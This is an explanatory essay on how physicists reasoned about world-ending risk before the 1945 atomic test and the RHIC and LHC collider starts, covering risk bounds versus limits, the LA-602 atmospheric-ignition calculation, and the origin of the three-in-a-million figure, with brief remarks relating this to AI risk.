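# Acceptable risk in the atmospheric ignition and particle collider safety assessments, and what it implies for AI

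## What does it mean to call a small chance of ending the world acceptable?

Physicists assessed whether an experiment could destroy the Earth before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started in the United States in 2000, and before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started in Europe in 2008. Each time, the people in charge decided that the danger was absent or small enough, and went ahead. The physicists' safety assessments are among the few records of how people have reasoned in practice about a very small chance of total catastrophe. They have gained new readers because some researchers now put the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence far higher than any figure the physicists discussed.

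### The three experiments

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, tested its first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Some of its physicists had worried that the heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy released would spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. The project's own theorists examined this possibility. Hans Bethe, who led them, said in a 1991 interview that they knew before the test that it could not happen, according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

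RHIC, at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, collides gold nuclei. In 1999 newspapers reported fears that the collisions might create a black hole, set off vacuum decay or produce a strangelet. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical transition of empty space to a lower-energy state, which would destroy all present matter as it spread. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of up, down and strange quarks that would convert ordinary matter into strange matter. The laboratory's director convened four physicists from MIT, Yale and the Institute for Advanced Study, including Jaffe and Busza. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found no reason to delay the machine.

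CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the LHC to collide protons at higher energies than any earlier collider. The main fear this time was that it would make a microscopic black hole that would grow by swallowing the Earth. CERN commissioned one safety review in 2003 and a later one from five physicists, four of them from its own theory division. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), the later review, found no basis for any conceivable threat.

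The Earth survived all three, but this does not show that the decisions were right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under a single very heavy transport unless someone reinforces it. Nobody does, and the transport crosses safely. Few people would call that a good decision just because the bridge held. Whether a risk is acceptable has to be judged on what the people involved knew beforehand.

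"Acceptable" is also a weaker word than "negligible". A patient may accept a sizeable risk in surgery for the operation's benefits without thinking the risk trivial. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) applies the same distinction to colliders. He argues that the benefits of an experiment might justify its risk but could never make that risk negligible. RHIC's defenders had claimed that the experiment was safe, which is different from claiming that the physics was worth the danger.

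### Limits, bounds and estimates

Much of the confusion about these cases arises because the same small probability can be an acceptable-risk limit, a risk estimate or a risk bound. An acceptable-risk limit is the highest probability of catastrophe at which someone would still go ahead. A risk estimate is a best judgement of the probability. A risk bound is a value that, according to some argument, the probability does not exceed; the true probability may be far lower, or zero.

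Suppose a couple planning a garden wedding for 12 June will accept a 10% chance of rain but will hire a marquee if the chance is any higher. Their 10% is a limit. It reflects how much they mind getting wet, so no weather record could prove it wrong. A forecaster studies the charts and puts the chance of rain that day at 10%, which is an estimate. A neighbour has only a diary, in which the last thirty 12ths of June were all dry. If the chance of rain on that date were 10% or more, thirty dry years in a row would happen less than one time in twenty, so he concludes that the chance is probably below 10%. This gives him an upper bound, but his diary is too short to show whether it rains on that date one year in fifteen or one year in a thousand.

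With a diary of only four years, the neighbour could not have ruled out any chance of rain much below 50%. A bound that high means that the evidence of safety is weak, not that rain is as likely as not, and the true risk could still be zero.

The collider reviewers based most of their figures on the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, and some of those collisions resemble the ones inside colliders. Ellis and colleagues reason that if such collisions were dangerous at any appreciable rate, those bodies would no longer exist. A number derived from this argument is an upper bound on the risk. Kent stresses that all the analyses of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider are consistent with a true risk of zero, and that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct.

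Kent proposes testing whether a bound is reassuring enough by imagining you know that the probability of catastrophe equals the bound, then asking whether you would still proceed. If you would, the bound is sufficient by itself, since the true probability is no higher. Otherwise, you need a further argument, such as the theoretical reasons for doubting that dangerous strangelets can exist. Kent cautions that the cosmic-ray bounds also depend on theoretical assumptions, so an error in the theory could undermine both the bounds and the further argument.

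To judge whether a risk is acceptable, someone has to compare the bound on its probability with a limit. Jaffe and colleagues calculated bounds for RHIC but explicitly declined to decide what upper limit would be acceptable, and relied in the end on their physical arguments that the dangerous event could not happen. The best-known number in this history, the three in a million that the writer Pearl Buck attributed to the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton, has been taken both as a limit on acceptable risk and as an estimate of the actual risk.

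### Expected deaths

Most attempts to derive a limit begin with expected deaths, which is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. For a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the sum is

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths.

Risk analysts often use the word "risk" to mean the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. This usage spread after the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power plants, and is now the standard technical meaning in many fields. A physicist who uses "risk" to mean probability alone can therefore call a one-in-a-million risk of ending the world tiny, while an analyst calls it enormous, even if they agree on every fact about the experiment.

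The figure of 8,000 deaths is meant for comparison, since the experiment would kill either everyone or nobody. Kent bases the comparison on two assumptions that are common in risk analysis. The first is that a community should regard a gamble as no better than the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The same aversion to risk leads sensible people to buy insurance even though insurers make a profit on average. The second is that each additional death is at least as bad as the one before, so a thousand deaths are at least a thousand times as bad as one. Together, these assumptions imply that a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is at least as bad as the certain death of 8,000. Kent then asks whether the authorities would permit the experiment if they knew it would kill exactly 8,000 people. If they would refuse, they should refuse the gamble too.

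Álvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's own panel on the strangelet danger, thought it "absurd" to multiply a bound on the probability of catastrophe by the world's population. He had a point if he meant that the product is only another bound. The expected number of deaths may be zero, so a critic would be wrong to report the product as the expected toll of running the machine. But Kent only used it to ask whether the bound was reassuring taken alone, and the multiplication is legitimate for that purpose.

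A more serious objection is that expected value may be a poor guide to one-off events. An insurer that covers a million houses can rely on expected losses because its actual losses will come out close to the average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives this long-run reasoning as one of the two main kinds of argument for choosing by expected value. It has little force for an experiment that could end the world, since nobody would be left to benefit from the long-run average. The other kind of argument does not depend on repetition. Mathematicians have shown that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain rules of consistency will choose as if maximising expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of how good or bad each outcome is. But this theorem does not determine how bad each outcome is, so someone can accept it and still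 hold that human extinction is far worse than 8 billion separate deaths, for instance because it also prevents all later generations.

Other critics think expected deaths is too lax a measure for large disasters, while De Rújula found it too strict. Suppose the choice is between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so anyone who goes by that measure must choose the second option. Many careful people would choose the first, because they would accept more expected deaths to avoid the bigger accident. Kent's position is closer to that of these critics than to De Rújula's. He holds that a risk that fails the expected-deaths test is unacceptable, but that one that passes may still be too high.

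### Consent, compensation and experience

Regulators routinely set limits for dangerous activities, and Kent compares the collider bounds with the limits British authorities apply to nuclear waste. The comparison is useful, but an experiment that could end the world differs from a dam, an airliner or a waste store in ways that matter for the limit.

Airline passengers choose to fly, but people who live below a dam usually did not choose the dam. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, observes that risks to a whole society tend to be imposed in this way, while individual risks are more often chosen. People below a dam can still object at a hearing, vote or move away, but nobody can move away from a risk to the planet. The Manhattan Project was secret, so people outside it could not have known there was anything to object to. The colliders were public, but that did not amount to asking the world's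 population for permission, and no one could have asked people not yet born.

After an ordinary accident, survivors can sue, insurers pay, and a government can rebuild. The threat of being sued gives the operator a financial reason to be careful. An experiment that killed everyone would leave no one to bring a claim and no court to hear it, so liability could not restrain the people running it as it restrains the owner of a chemical plant.

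Assessors also have no past accidents to learn from. Engineers know how often a familiar component fails because its failures have been recorded for years, but for a new type of component they have only experts' estimates. A world-ending experiment will always be like the new component, because no one would survive an accident to record it. Past survival is a poorer substitute for an accident record than it seems, because only surviving planets have observers who can count their past survivals. Risk statisticians call this bias an observer selection effect.

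The reviewers therefore had to rely on scientific argument, and science normally tolerates far more error than this problem allows. Kent explains in a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, that researchers routinely drop hypotheses with at most a 1% chance of being right, because their subject would otherwise advance much more slowly. When everyone's life is at stake, a 1% chance that the reassuring argument contains a mistake is alarmingly high, and Kent considers even a one-in-a-million chance alarmingly high.

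### Per experiment and per year

A probability of catastrophe means little unless we know what activity or period it covers. The 1945 test was a single event, so its risk is naturally stated per experiment. A collider runs for years, and Jaffe and colleagues stated their results as the probability of one dangerous event over RHIC's whole planned life of about ten years. Safety regulators often state their limits per year.

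If each year has the same independent probability *p* of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *n* × *p* as long as that product is small. A risk of one in a million per year comes to about ten in a million over a decade and 63% over a million years.

Specialists have made mistakes about how small risks accumulate. De Rújula, Arnon Dar and Ulrich Heinz had a small bound on the risk from running RHIC for ten years, and they concluded from it that the collider would be safe to run for an immensely longer time. In effect, they calculated how long it would take for the bound to add up to certainty, then called that whole period safe. Kent pointed out that their bound was compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth during that period.

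The formula also assumes that each year carries an independent chance of disaster, as with floods or engine failures. The physics cases fit this assumption badly, because most of the doubt concerned what the laws of nature allow. If air cannot sustain a fusion reaction at the temperatures a bomb produces, repeating the test will not ignite it, and if it can, the first test of that size would probably ignite it. Nearly all the risk then falls on the first test, and spreading it evenly over later years would understate the danger of starting. Colliders are an intermediate case, because a dangerous event that was possible but very rare would keep adding risk for as long as the machine ran.

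How small must the chance of catastrophe be before some people may take that risk on behalf of everyone, and who is entitled to decide? The physicists answered in practice by going ahead, mostly without naming a limit. AI developers face the same question, but the published probabilities of catastrophe from AI are thousands of times higher.

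## How did the Manhattan Project physicists rule out igniting the atmosphere?

The fear arose in Berkeley, California, in July 1942, three years before the first bomb test. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, had gathered a small group of theorists to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those who attended.

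An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller was already more interested in fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse in large numbers only when they are hot enough to collide hard. The group hoped that the heat of an atomic bomb would ignite a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller then asked what the same heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei also release energy when they react.

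### Bethe's answer and the wartime record

In a 1991 interview, which the journalist John Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. The two men met at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts Compton's later recollection that they concluded only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe.

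Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". Each nitrogen nucleus has seven protons, so two of them repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance. Bethe recalled that the calculation soon convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer when he returned. The physicists later learned that even liquid deuterium, which they had expected to ignite easily, was very hard to set off with an atomic bomb.

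Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos. Bethe remembered "one or two very good papers" that settled the matter. The paper now usually cited is LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the test, though many accounts present it as the calculation that cleared the bomb for testing. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but only references to it seem to have surfaced. The wartime reasoning was probably similar, though nobody can check this without the text.

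The scientists' accounts of how sure they were do not quite agree. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain. On the day of the test, he worried that the initiator, which he had helped to design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had carried greater risks than a hydrogen bomb would, because the earlier conclusions depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was defending the hydrogen bomb at the time, which gave him a reason to play up the contrast. James Conant, a chemist who helped to run the wartime programme, watched the test. The flash lasted much longer than he had expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility that people around him had joked about minutes earlier.

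### Which reaction to fear

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller examined whether a fusion reaction in the air would sustain itself or die out. A small region of very hot air gains energy from fusion and loses energy by radiation. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more than it loses. They therefore compared the highest plausible estimate of the gains with a sound estimate of the losses.

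The physicists focused on reactions between nitrogen nuclei because oxygen, argon and the other common nuclei in air are much more stable and would yield little energy. Hydrogen worried them slightly, since a bomb that boiled the sea could fill the air above it with steam. But they found that a hydrogen nucleus presents a smaller target to nitrogen than another nitrogen nucleus does, so steam would not make matters worse than the case they were already assuming. They also asked whether the fragments of one nitrogen reaction could react with fresh nitrogen and add to the heat. Experimenters had measured how readily nitrogen reacts with neutrons and with helium nuclei at some of the relevant energies, and even the peak cross-sections, or effective target areas, were only about an eighth of a barn (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres).

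The main reaction was therefore nitrogen with nitrogen. Nobody had measured its cross-section, and the three men made it a rule to exaggerate the danger wherever a quantity was uncertain.

Konopinski and his co-authors applied the rule to the energy released. Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways that release different amounts of energy. The physicists assumed that every reaction would produce a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus and release 17.7 MeV. (An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of energy; an ordinary chemical reaction releases a few electronvolts per molecule.) One rarer reaction releases more, but as gamma rays, which would escape without heating the air.

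They applied it again to the cross-section, which they set at about 2 barns, the geometric size of two nitrogen nuclei. This assumes that two nuclei react whenever they touch. One version of the calculation kept the 2 barns at every energy, ignoring the electrical repulsion between the nuclei. A second version reduced the cross-section at low energies according to George Gamow's theory of how often a nucleus tunnels through the repulsion. The first version was deliberately unrealistic, but nobody needed to trust Gamow's theory to accept its result.

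### How hot air loses energy

At these temperatures, electrons no longer stay attached to nuclei. When a free electron passes a nucleus, it changes speed and direction and gives off an X-ray. Physicists call this radiation bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Air is transparent to it, so the X-rays carry energy out of the hot region.

The electrons have to receive that energy before they can radiate it. The fragments of a fusion reaction share their energy most readily with particles of similar mass, as a billiard ball passes on its speed more easily to another ball than to a grain of sand. The nuclei therefore heat up first and the electrons stay cooler. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the temperature at which the electrons would gain energy from the nuclei as fast as they lost it as X-rays. They assumed that all the fusion energy went to the nuclei first, which again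 exaggerated the danger because the air cools through its electrons.

A fireball large or dense enough to trap its own radiation, as a star does, still could not have stayed hot enough to keep the air burning. The three men explained that trapped radiation has an enormous heat capacity at high temperature, because its energy rises with the fourth power of the temperature. By a rough calculation, fusing every nitrogen nucleus in a cubic metre of air would release about 5.5 × 10¹³ joules. Trapped in that cubic metre as radiation, this energy would produce a temperature of about 16 million degrees, roughly that of the Sun's centre. Nitrogen nuclei almost never fuse with each other at that temperature.

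### The safety factor

The result of the comparison is a ratio:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second.

If the ratio is above 1, the reaction dies out. The ratio is in the thousands at comparatively low temperatures and falls as the air gets hotter, because the rate of fusion climbs steeply once more nuclei move fast enough to overcome their repulsion, while radiation increases more gently. It reaches its lowest value, 1.6, just above 116 billion degrees, which physicists often express as an energy, 10 MeV.

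Konopinski, Marvin and Teller give a margin of 1.6 in their abstract but about 2.5 in the body of the report. The two figures probably refer to different temperatures. The 2.5 appears in a passage about temperatures approaching 10 MeV, while the abstract places the 1.6 slightly above 10 MeV, where the margin was still falling. The lower figure serves as the worst case.

A factor of 1.6 is a thin safety margin. If the gains had been more than 60% higher than assumed, they would have exceeded the losses. Konopinski and his co-authors were uneasy about this and wanted better measurements of the cross-section, even though they thought temperatures near 10 MeV were hardly possible. But the 1.6 was a worst-case figure, like the risk bounds in the collider reviews. It already included the exaggerations described above, so the real margin was larger by an amount they could not state.

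Later experiments showed that the calculation in LA-602 was conservative. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure fusion between nitrogen nuclei and between oxygen nuclei. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists on the project, said that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the government wanted the data. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured probability of fusion was smaller than the geometric value in LA-602.

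### How much air a bomb would have to heat

The safety factor applies to air that is already hot, but a bomb would first have to heat a large volume of air at once. A fast helium nucleus carries most of the energy from each fusion reaction. In air this hot, it travels about 57 metres on average before transferring its energy to the air. In a smaller fireball, most of the helium nuclei would escape into cold air, and the reaction would lose its main source of heat. The critical sphere therefore has a radius of about 57 metres.

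The energy needed to heat that sphere to 10 MeV is easy to estimate. Its volume is

4/3 × π × 57³ ≈ 780,000 cubic metres.

Air at sea level contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms per cubic metre, so the sphere contains about 3.9 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, which is one and a half times the temperature. The nuclei alone then need

3.9 × 10³¹ × 15 MeV ≈ 5.8 × 10³² MeV ≈ 9 × 10¹⁹ joules,

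or about 22,000 megatons of TNT. The electrons would need a great deal more on top.

The first test bomb released about 20 kilotons, roughly a millionth of the energy required, even if all of it had gone into heating the sphere. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would be available for this, which raises the shortfall to a factor of about a hundred million. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released 50 megatons, which would have been less than a four-hundredth of the energy required even if all of it had heated the sphere.

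The three men also considered the reaction that turns two nitrogen nuclei into carbon and oxygen. Carbon and oxygen nuclei carry more charge than helium, so they travel less far, and a sphere of air with a radius of about 7 metres would be enough to stop them. By the same calculation as before, heating this smaller sphere would take only about 40 megatons, or 2,000 times the energy of the first test. The largest hydrogen bombs have a total yield that high, but they would fall short if only a small share of it heated the air. The main protection is that this reaction releases less energy than the one that makes helium. Its safety factor is therefore higher, and even air that reached the required temperature would cool faster than it burned.

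Konopinski and his co-authors suspected that hydrogen bombs might be more dangerous than fission bombs. Much of the energy inside a fission bomb turns into radiation, which escapes through the air. Deuterium nuclei have only a single charge, so the electrons around them radiate much less, and more of the energy would stay in moving particles that could heat the air. The abstract therefore limits its reassurance to the bombs "now under consideration" and then turns to another source of energy loss that would apply to larger ones.

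### Inverse Compton scattering and the closing caveats

X-rays leaving a small fireball seldom hit anything, but in a fireball hundreds of metres across, many would strike a fast electron on the way out. The X-ray usually gains energy from the electron in such a collision. Because of this effect, called inverse Compton scattering, larger fireballs lose energy faster for their size, whereas a bonfire holds its heat better as it grows. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller treated the edge of a growing fireball as a flat burning front and concluded that this energy loss would stop it within a few hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

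In the abstract, the authors call a chain reaction in air impossible, but they are less certain on the last page. There they conceded a distant possibility that some "less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres could be a worldwide catastrophe, through the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination of the air. Complete fusion of the nitrogen within 300 metres would release about 1.5 million megatons. They called it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and considered unlimited spreading even less likely. They described further work as highly desirable because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

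These last sentences matter because the rule of exaggerating every danger only protects against errors in quantities the authors had thought of. It would not have helped if they had left out an important reaction, as the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb did in 1954.

The Manhattan Project's internal history was more confident. It repeated the results of the calculations and declared that "science and common sense" had assured that igniting the atmosphere was impossible. It added that matter in the observable universe appears to be stable, which is evidence against any easy way of igniting it. However, it could not fully explain exploding stars and acknowledged that understanding them better would help answer the question.

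### Bethe and Bridgman in 1946

Bethe (1946) gave the public a version of the argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* five months before LA-602. The US Navy was preparing to explode atomic bombs among ships at Bikini Atoll that summer, one of them under water, and people had written to scientists to ask whether the ocean might burn. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller showed that air would cool faster than it burned even at temperatures no bomb could heat it to, while Bethe argued from the temperatures that bombs actually produce.

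An atomic bomb contains far more inert material than explosive, including the firing mechanism and the reflector that sends neutrons back into the core. The explosion heats all of this material too, so the surrounding air or water reaches only about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star was then estimated to be at about 20 million degrees, and even there reactions are slow. A star takes several million years to use up its carbon by reactions with hydrogen, which Bethe estimated was 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion. Two hydrogen nuclei can also fuse directly, but they must emit a positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart, and this happens extremely rarely. This reaction would take billions of years to consume a star's hydrogen even at 20 million degrees, and it would be slower still at a million.

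Several scientists had asked Bethe why stars burn if water cannot. He answered that a star is so large that its radiation takes a very long time to escape, so slow reactions are enough to keep it hot. A bomb heats only a tiny volume of water, and radiation carries the energy into the cold water around it almost immediately.

Bethe did not think this was a large extrapolation from what physicists had measured. The nuclei around a bomb move more slowly than those in laboratory experiments, and he considered it much safer to extend known physics to lower energies than to higher ones. The main danger was a resonance, an energy at which two nuclei happen to react unusually readily. He reported that even with the strongest possible resonance, the reaction would fall short of sustaining itself by many powers of ten. He also noted that stars contain all the elements common in air and water and have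 not consumed them. He treated this only as supplementary evidence, because physicists know the temperature inside stars from theory. The collider reviewers later relied heavily on the same kind of reasoning, using cosmic rays instead of stars, and met the same difficulty.

Bethe concluded that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins", though he wanted a detailed review before anyone tested a much-improved design. He ended by saying the danger of atomic war was immeasurably greater than any danger of burning the sea.

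Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize later that year for his work on high pressures, did not think such calculations could settle the matter. He wrote to Bethe before the underwater test, admitting that he was ignorant of nuclear physics. He argued that no human mind has enough imagination to foresee what will happen far inside new territory, and that the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. He did not really expect the Earth to burn, but he feared that if the public later learned how flimsy the safety argument had been, people would turn against science and suppress its freedom.

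Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, forwarded the letter in March 1946 to General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project. The letter may have prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write up their work, but there is no direct evidence of this. If it did, the report came too late for the Navy's underwater bomb test on 25 July, about three weeks before the date on LA-602.

Bridgman's objection is hard to answer with more physics, because it concerns what the physicists might have missed. But Bethe's argument from temperature and LA-602's argument from radiation are partly independent, so an error in one would not necessarily have invalidated the other. Someone who shared Bridgman's doubts could reasonably have trusted the two together more than either one alone.

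### Dudley's revival of the question

In November 1975, H. C. Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, revived the fear in "The Ultimate Catastrophe," published in the *Bulletin*. He described a nuclear explosion that would ignite the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans and melt the planet to its core. He also cited the three-in-a-million probability that Pearl Buck had reported from her interview with Compton.

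Bethe replied that no such probability had ever existed. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote, according to the Inside Science article *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. He was right about the air itself, since the laws of physics either allow nitrogen to burn in this way or they do not. But people can be more or less confident that they do not, and in 1946 Teller and his co-authors expressed less than complete confidence on the last page of their paper. Bethe was writing in 1976, after the Oak Ridge measurements and decades of tests with bombs thousands of times as powerful as the first.

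The government also asked Roger Batzel, director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to reassess the danger. His staff had simulated the problem on a computer, as Dudley wanted, with assumptions as favourable to ignition as they could make them. In one run they released 375 megatons into the air within a fraction of a microsecond, from a source much lighter for its power than they believed anyone could build. Radiation quickly cooled the air around the source, and the reactions stopped after producing less than 2.5% of the energy put in. For the ocean, the modellers assumed more than 100 times as much deuterium as seawater contains. Batzel reported that it was "completely impossible" for the atmosphere or the sea to sustain fusion.

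Dudley accepted some of the criticism but offered further scenarios, now emphasizing the fusion of ordinary hydrogen in the ocean. Bernard Feld, the *Bulletin*'s editor, closed the exchange by joking that another reply from Bethe might set off a chain reaction that the journal could not contain. Feld noted that ordinary hydrogen, unlike deuterium, fuses only under conditions like those inside the Sun, for reasons Bethe had explained in 1946. Dudley's critics had calculated whether a reaction could release energy faster than it escaped, but Dudley had not done so for any of his scenarios.

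### What it would take to burn an ocean

In 1979, two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published the most general treatment, *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*. They asked what any planet's air or sea would have to be like for a nuclear detonation to travel through it indefinitely, rather than whether a particular bomb could ignite the Earth. They distinguished detonations in which the matter is about as hot as the radiation passing through it from those in which the matter is much hotter. LA-602 had mostly concerned the second case, where radiation escapes from hot air, and had covered trapped radiation only briefly. Weaver and Wood worked out the necessary conditions for both cases and included the effect of fusion products that trigger further fusion. They concluded that neither the Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans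 could carry such a detonation under any circumstances.

The real ocean is also far from meeting their conditions for ignition. About one hydrogen atom in 6,000 in seawater is deuterium. Weaver and Wood calculated that an ocean with twenty times as much, one in 300, could in principle ignite, but only if triggered by a release of about 20 million megatons. That is 400,000 times the yield of the Tsar Bomba, and they called it "fantastic". Even an explosion of that size would not ignite the real ocean, because it contains too little deuterium.

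## Where does the three-in-a-million figure come from?

The three-in-a-million figure, the number people now most often attach to the first atomic test, comes from a 1959 newspaper supplement and not from any of the physicists' calculations. On 8 March that year, nearly fourteen years after the test, *The American Weekly* ran "The bomb – the end of the world?" by Pearl Buck, a novelist who had won the Nobel Prize in Literature. She described a conversation with Arthur Compton about the day during the war when Oppenheimer came to tell him that an atomic bomb might ignite the air or the sea. Few people outside the project had heard of this fear before. LA-602 stayed secret until 1973, so Buck's readers could not check her account against it.

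### What Buck wrote

Buck's article mostly quotes Compton directly. Compton explains that hydrogen nuclei can combine and release energy, as they do in the Sun, and that the heat of an atomic bomb might be enough to start this in sea water or, less easily, in the nitrogen of the air. The three-in-a-million figure appears near the end, where Buck paraphrases him instead. In that passage, which Inside Science reprints, Compton says he would not have gone on with the project if calculation had proved that the chances of vaporising the Earth were "more than approximately three in one million". Buck then adds, "Calculation proved the figures slightly less – and the project continued."

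Buck attributes the acceptable-risk limit in the first sentence to Compton, but she does not attribute the risk estimate in the second to anyone. Compton may have told her the estimate, or it may be her own way of explaining why the project went ahead. She does not say who calculated it, when, or how. Her wording covers any way the explosion might vaporise the Earth, so the number apparently applies to the sea as well as the air.

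Buck also quotes Compton as saying that people should sooner accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than run any risk of ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with the limit. Taken literally, that rules out even a one-in-a-million chance. Compton may have felt that odds so small amounted to no chance at all, as most people do when they board an aeroplane. But Buck's article still attributes two different policies to him, refusing any chance and accepting one below some limit.

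### Compton's memoir

Compton had already told the story in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. In that version, he and Oppenheimer talk by the lake in Michigan and agree to press on with the bomb, because German scientists might be building one too, while Oppenheimer's group continues its calculations. Compton gave no numerical limit for the risk, but wrote that atomic bombs must never be made unless the group reached a "firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea.

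In his memoir, Compton required the calculations to show that ignition could not happen, whereas in Buck's article he would accept a small enough chance of it. The accounts would be consistent if Buck had asked how firm a conclusion he had needed and Compton had replied with a number, but this is only a guess, because nobody recorded such a question.

The science writer Philip Ball doubts that Buck learned much from talking to Compton. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he points out that many of her quotations repeat the memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview really took place. The sentence about Nazi slavery is one of the repeated ones. This is a good reason to distrust the article as a transcript, but it does not explain the number, which Buck could not have copied from Compton's account of the lakeside meeting. Either Compton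 supplied it in some other way, or Buck misunderstood something he told her.

Compton himself was an imprecise witness. Ball finds his account of the meeting "a little odd", because Compton first suggests that the alarming news was the discovery of nuclear fusion. Physicists had already produced fusion in an accelerator in 1932, and in 1939 Bethe had worked out the main reactions that power the Sun. Compton presumably meant the newer idea that fusion could power a bomb. If he misremembered this, he could also have misremembered a probability.

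### Whether anyone calculated a probability

Kent looked in LA-602 for the source of the figure and found no estimate of the risk, nor any result that one could be derived from. He writes that it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the number.

The three-in-a-million figure cannot be derived from the report's safety factor of 1.6, which is a ratio of energies, not a probability. If a rope can hold 1.6 times its planned load, the chance that it will snap still depends on how much ropes of that make vary, which the manufacturer can find out by breaking a few hundred of them. To estimate the chance of igniting the atmosphere, the theorists would have needed a range of possible values for the nitrogen cross-section, a probability for each value, and some allowance for reactions they had overlooked. Instead, they chose the worst value they thought possible and checked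 whether the reaction would still die out. That method can show that a reaction fails under the assumptions, but it cannot produce a probability.

LA-602 also came after the test, so any calculation that satisfied Compton must have been an earlier one. It could have been Bethe's 1942 work or the missing 1943 report, which could in principle contain a probability. But Konopinski and Teller gave no probability when they returned to the subject in 1946, and Bethe insisted that there had never been one.

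The words "slightly less" are themselves suspicious. The physicists had found that a bomb would fall short of heating enough air by a factor of about a hundred million. Odds calculated from results like that would be unlikely to fall just under a limit Compton had already chosen. The closeness is easier to explain if somebody chose the limit afterwards to fit the result, or if Buck was giving a story a neat ending.

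Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had read neither Bethe's work on the problem nor Konopinski's much better work, so the fear was "still spooking in his mind" when he gave the interview. But Bethe's memory was not exact, since he placed the interview in 1947 or 1948. It would also be strange if Compton, who had demanded a firm conclusion, never asked what it was. He probably heard the verdict without studying the argument. In that case he could have told Buck that the calculations had come out well, but he would not have known by how much.

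### Whether Compton said it

Bethe gave two different explanations of the number. In his 1976 reply to Dudley in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. When Kent put the question to him through the physicist Kurt Gottfried in April 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and added that it was "far, far too large". Bethe does not seem to have been present at Compton's conversation with Buck, so both explanations were guesses.

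Bethe was more reliable on the physics. According to Gottfried, he considered the analysis by Konopinski and his colleagues definitive. He thought no bomb could plausibly create the conditions for ignition, so a probability would be meaningless. Strictly, this is inconsistent with his view that three in a million is too large, but he presumably meant that anyone who insisted on a number should pick a far smaller one.

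Kent thinks Compton probably did say it. As far as Kent knows, Compton never tried to correct Buck's account. If she had misunderstood him, he could easily have said so, and he had a strong motive to, since she had told a mass readership that he was willing to gamble with the future of humanity. Kent infers that the statement reflected Compton's views, and that Compton presumably thought an actual risk of three in a million was roughly the most that was acceptable for the Allied war effort, even though the figure itself had no justification.

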